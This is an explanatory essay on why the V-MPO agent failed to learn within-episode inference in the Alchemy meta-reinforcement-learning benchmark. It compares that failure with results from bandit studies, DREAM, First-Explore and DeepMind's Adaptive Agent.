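An agent that worked out the chemistry could have scored nearly twice as much as V-MPO did. Training favours policies that score higher, so something must have kept V-MPO from finding a much better policy. Perhaps learning within the episode didn't increase reward, or a crude strategy already scored too well for training to replace it. V-MPO may have needed to learn to run tests and to use the results at the same time, or it may have represented the potions badly. Discounting, a short memory or too little training could also explain the gap. Researchers can check each explanation's predictions against the published results.

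### Whether learning was worth the cost

Finding out a hidden fact may not be worthwhile, even when the best action depends on it. Lange and Sprekeler worked out when this happens in a game with two levers in *Learning Not to Learn* (2020). One lever always pays 0. The other pays μ on average, and the game draws a new μ for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. Payouts vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ, and the player has *T* pulls.

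If the player tests the uncertain lever *n* times and then sticks with whichever lever looks better, its expected total is

−*n* + E[(*T* − *n*) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

Here μ̂ is the player's estimate of μ after the tests. The player loses 1 point per test on average. The second term is the gain from staying with the uncertain lever when it looks good. A player who never tests the uncertain lever earns 0.

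The calculation is simplest when payouts have no noise, because a single test then reveals μ exactly:

| Spread of μ between episodes (σₚ) | Average gain per later pull | Shortest episode in which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 0.396 | 4 pulls |

Learning is therefore worthwhile when tasks differ a lot, when a few tests are enough to tell them apart, and when the episode is long enough to use what the tests reveal. Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTM agents with reward on a grid of such games, and the agents behaved as the theory predicted. In some games they tested the uncertain lever and adapted, while in others they always chose the safe one.

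Alchemy easily meets all three conditions. Its chemistries differ greatly, one trial usually rules out most of them, and the player then has nine more trials to use what it has learned. The ideal observer's score showed that a player loses very little reward while working out the rules. Even a player who treated all 48 combinations of potion colour and stone appearance as unrelated would have 120 potions per episode to test them. V-MPO's fixed behaviour was therefore not the best response to the game.

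Training can also settle on fixed behaviour even when learning would earn more reward. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a bandit game with settings just inside the range where learning is optimal. Some networks learned to test the uncertain lever, but others never tried it. Further from the edge of that range, all 1,000 networks behaved alike. This result alone gives little reason to expect the same failure in Alchemy, where learning greatly increases reward, but Alchemy is also much harder to learn.

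### A heuristic that earns half the ideal score

The random heuristic earns 51 per cent of the ideal observer's score without inferring anything, because the markers show when a stone has reached its highest value. A network could easily find a similar strategy early in training. Training would continue after that, so the agent would get stuck with the strategy only if small steps towards inference earned no extra points or lost some.

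Some small improvements in play do earn points in Alchemy. If a stone is one step from the top on a full cube, a potion picked at random will bring it there one time in six. A player with a poor memory of what the potions do would still gain by picking the right colour even slightly more often than that. Unlike in the two-potion game with a safe third choice, a player in Alchemy does not have to give up a guaranteed reward to test a potion.

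Remembering which potions have no effect on a stone also helps. On a full cube, a player who avoided those potions but otherwise chose at random would need, on average, half as many potions as the random heuristic to bring the stone to the top.

Other steps are harder. When edges are missing, the only route to the top may first lower a stone's value, so a player who knows only part of the route can lose points by starting it. Small gains are also hard to detect because scores vary by about 50 points from one episode to the next. An improvement of 1 point per episode would only match the standard error of the average after about 2,500 episodes. V-MPO trained on millions of episodes, so this noise should have slowed its progress but not stopped it.

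AlKhamissi and colleagues' agent scored well above the heuristic on ordinary game reward once it could choose potions by colour, which also suggests that the game's scoring alone does not explain V-MPO's failure. Penalties for wasted potions raised the agent's score further, so inference is probably harder to learn when using potions at random loses little reward.

### Learning to test and learning to use the results

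A test doesn't help an agent that can't yet use the result, but the agent has to see results to learn how to use them. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*.

They illustrate this with a small game. In a practice round, the agent picks one of several actions, only one of which reveals which task it faces. In the scored round, only one action earns a point, and the correct action depends on the task. At first the agent doesn't know how to use the revealed information, so the informative practice action seems worthless and the agent picks it only by accident. With 8 actions and random choices 10 per cent of the time, that happens about once in 80 episodes. Each time, the agent gets one chance to learn the right response to one of the tasks.

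Their method, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. During training, each task has an identifying label. One policy learns to solve tasks from a compressed version of the label that keeps only the information needed for the solution. A second policy earns reward for actions that reveal this information. In the test there is no label, so the first policy relies on what the second has discovered. Liu and colleagues prove that in their simple setting, the ratio of the samples needed by ordinary end-to-end training to those needed by DREAM grows exponentially with the length of the practice round.

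The same problem appeared in a grid world where the destinations of coloured buses change from task to task. Two agents trained end to end scored no higher than an agent could without exploring. They walked to the goal instead of finding out where the buses went, while DREAM learned to try the useful buses.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, identify two conditions for this kind of failure:

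- the best policy has to give up immediate reward in order to explore;
- exploring raises the total only if the agent then uses the results reliably.

Researchers tested RL², the standard method of training a network with memory on total reward, on a bandit task where the first lever always gives 0.5 points. The other levers give 0 on average, but the best of them gives more than 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first lever, scoring exactly 50 points in 100 pulls. Its average over the five runs was 56.1, against 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When the researchers reduced the first lever's reward to 0, RL² explored and did well, even though less reward was available.

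A method that trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combines them after training, scored 127.7 on the harder bandit task. In a maze where reward locations are more often bad than good, RL² learned to spin on the spot and earned exactly 0, while the separate policies earned 0.47 out of a possible 0.64.

V-MPO used more potions than the ideal observer in the first trial, and its moves effectively revealed the chemistry. An agent caught in the same trap should have avoided using potions. Exploring in Alchemy also often earns a reward immediately, as in the earlier example with one stone and one unknown potion, so Alchemy is closer to the version of the bandit on which RL² succeeded.

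It is therefore unclear whether V-MPO had the problem that rewarding exploration separately would address. Wang and colleagues also caution that no one had shown that methods like DREAM work on tasks that a program generates by combining many hidden parts.

### Potion colours that do not yet matter

The results best fit the explanation that V-MPO represented the potions in a form that made inference hard to learn. The main evidence is that the agent learned to adapt within an episode when it had to count stones and potions during training, although the counting task gave it no information about the chemistry.

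V-MPO could recognise potion colours, however. When it received the true chemistry as input, it learned from reward alone to pick the right potions from the standard list. In the ordinary game, it may have had no incentive to keep track of colours.

Before any test, each colour is equally likely to have each of the six effects, so an agent that remembers nothing about earlier potions gains nothing by telling colours apart. Remembering results doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which colour produced them. The agent therefore needs both abilities before either raises its score. Testing potions and using the results depend on each other in the same way, but here the dependence is between two parts of the network's processing.

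In a toy model, the benefit of inference is *c* × *m*, where *c* is how well the network tracks colours and *m* is how strongly its choices depend on remembered results. If *c* is 0.01, raising *m* by 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the benefit. If another training task has already raised *c* to 0.5, the same change adds 0.05. When both values start small, training on reward alone could spend a long time on a plateau where each small step raises the score, but only slightly.

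This account fits most of the results of giving agents extra help. When agents receive the true chemistry as input, colours matter from the first potion. When they receive the ideal observer's belief state, colours matter once one test has given a result. The counting task trains the network to track colours whether or not it remembers anything. Predicting the chemistry helped much less, and the network must combine colours with remembered results before its errors on that task fall by much.

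AlKhamissi and colleagues' agent fits too, since it used its memory only when it could choose potions by colour.

The evidence for this account is still indirect. Nobody has measured how well V-MPO tracked colours, and the counting task could instead have helped by giving frequent feedback. If colours were the obstacle, counting potions alone should help almost as much as counting both potions and stones.

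### Discounting

V-MPO discounts future rewards, so a reward one trial later keeps only about 1 per cent of its value in the 3D game, compared with 82 per cent in the symbolic one.

Suppose a test in trial 1 gains one point in each of the nine later trials. In training, those nine points would count as about 3.8 in the symbolic game and 0.01 in 3D. To make up for a loss of 1 point in trial 1, the test would have to gain about 0.27 points in each later trial in the symbolic game and about 91 in 3D, which is twice the maximum score for a trial.

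Discounting can therefore explain why a 3D agent would not give up points to learn something useful in later trials, but it doesn't explain the failure in the symbolic game, where the counting agent learned to adapt with the same discount.

The lack of an incentive to reveal the chemistry does not fully explain the failure in 3D either. V-MPO revealed the chemistry without needing such an incentive, and using that knowledge would have raised its score in the current trial.

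Pinon and colleagues argue in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* that planning before each move is especially useful when reward comes long after the information needed to earn it. Their program scored higher than V-MPO, but it also learned by prediction, so its score does not show that delay was V-MPO's main difficulty.

### Memory, tuning and training budget

A transformer with too short a memory could not connect a potion used in trial 1 with a choice in trial 6. Wang and colleagues do not list V-MPO's memory length in their table of settings. In this type of transformer, each layer can use stored activity from the layer below, so the maximum reach is the number of stored steps times the number of layers. V-MPO's six layers would need 34 stored steps to cover a symbolic episode of 200 steps, and 750 to cover a 3D episode of 4,500.

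A short memory is therefore a more plausible problem in 3D than in the symbolic game. The counting agent also used fewer potions in later symbolic trials. Its memory was probably as long as the ordinary agent's, and if so, that length was enough for it to do this.

Tuning is harder to rule out. The published settings do not include V-MPO's learning rate, and the search over settings was small. Some agents that did learn to adapt had a discount that rose during training, which V-MPO apparently lacked. Lange and Sprekeler raised it from 0.4 to 0.999 in their bandit experiments, and AlKhamissi and colleagues also raised theirs. A low discount early on lets an agent learn from nearby rewards before distant ones add noise. Neither team reports how its agent would have done with a fixed discount, so the schedule may not have mattered.

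Lange and Sprekeler also gave their agents a bonus for varied actions and gradually removed it, which they found important. The published settings for V-MPO include no such bonus, although the algorithm limits how quickly the policy can change.

More training might also have helped, since an agent on a plateau can seem to have stopped learning until shortly before it improves. But the counting agent did much better in the same game without a larger network, so V-MPO's size and memory design were not the limit. Even if more training would have worked, reward alone was a much slower way to teach the network to infer.

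### Why bandits were easier

Many agents trained on reward have learned to adapt to hidden payoffs in bandits, sometimes almost as well as the best possible player. An agent that gets a good result from lever 2 can remember to pull it again, because lever 2 stays the same for the whole episode. In symbolic Alchemy, the stones and the potions' places in the list change between trials, so repeating the same action is no better than guessing.

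Bandits also pay after every pull, while most moves in Alchemy earn no points, and a bandit agent has far less to remember.

### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes a much richer example of success, an agent called AdA. AdA plays in XLand 2.0, a 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks include production rules, which replace some objects with others when a certain condition is met. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn into a purple cube. The game can hide a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the condition that triggers it.

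AdA gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory between them, with its weights frozen. In the first trials it tries different combinations of objects, and once it finds a solution, it carries that solution out faster. On more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new test tasks, its score improved with more trials. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

Unlike V-MPO, AdA's algorithm also trained the agent to predict rewards, future returns and its own actions up to four steps ahead. For the first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned through distillation from a smaller, already trained teacher. The 3D Alchemy agents received the same kickstarting, but their teachers had trained on a single chemistry, while AdA's had trained on the same kind of varied tasks as AdA.

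AdA also had a curriculum. It trained on the tasks from which it seemed to have the most left to learn, rather than on tasks drawn at random. The selected tasks were simple at first and became harder as it improved. V-MPO, by contrast, trained on chemistries with every number of missing edges from the start.

The Adaptive Agents Team tested which parts mattered by changing them one at a time:

- *Curriculum.* Agents trained on tasks drawn at random did much worse than those with a curriculum.
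- *Memory.* A plain recurrent network adapted poorly. Adding attention to stored past activity recovered most of the transformer's performance, and longer memories helped further.
- *Size and variety.* Larger transformers adapted better, as did agents trained on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million.
- *Distillation.* A student that learned from a partly trained copy of the same design scored higher than its teacher, even when the comparison counted the teacher's training too.

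The researchers used one training run per setting in these comparisons because they had seen little variation between runs. All the results come from XLand, so they suggest what might help in Alchemy but don't show that it would.

| | Lange and Sprekeler's bandits | AdA, single player | V-MPO, symbolic Alchemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the agent | Average payoff of one lever | Some or all production rules, in many tasks | The chemistry |
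| What changes between attempts | Nothing except random variation in payouts | The direction the agent faces at the start | The stones, the potions and their places in the list |
| Choice of training tasks | Random | Curriculum | Random |
| Stated length of training | 30,000 episodes | 100 billion steps | 20 billion steps |
| Teacher | None | Trained on varied tasks | None |

The second row of the table may matter most. AdA's task resets to almost the same starting position after every trial, so an agent that has found a solution can repeat it. In Alchemy, a player must apply what it learned about one set of stones and potions to another. AdA's improvement therefore shows that it used its experience, but not that it worked out the hidden rules in a general form. A task that changed the objects between trials but kept the same rules would match Alchemy more closely.

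Norman and Clune point out that AdA always tried to maximise its score in the current trial, so it might struggle in games where exploring means giving up points. V-MPO did not need to give up points to discover the chemistry either.

The two sets of scores are not comparable. The Adaptive Agents Team divided AdA's score by the score of a version the team had trained further on the test tasks, while Alchemy has an ideal observer whose score is a nearly exact upper limit. The two projects also differ in algorithm, network size, curriculum, teacher and game, so comparing them can't show which difference made AdA succeed.

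Researchers could test some of these differences within Alchemy. Wang and colleagues note that fixing parts of the chemistry makes the game much simpler. V-MPO could start with full, unrotated cubes and only one unknown colour pair, then move on to harder chemistries as it improved. With one pair unknown, a single test would show what both colours do, so the agent would benefit from tracking colours and remembering results much earlier in training.
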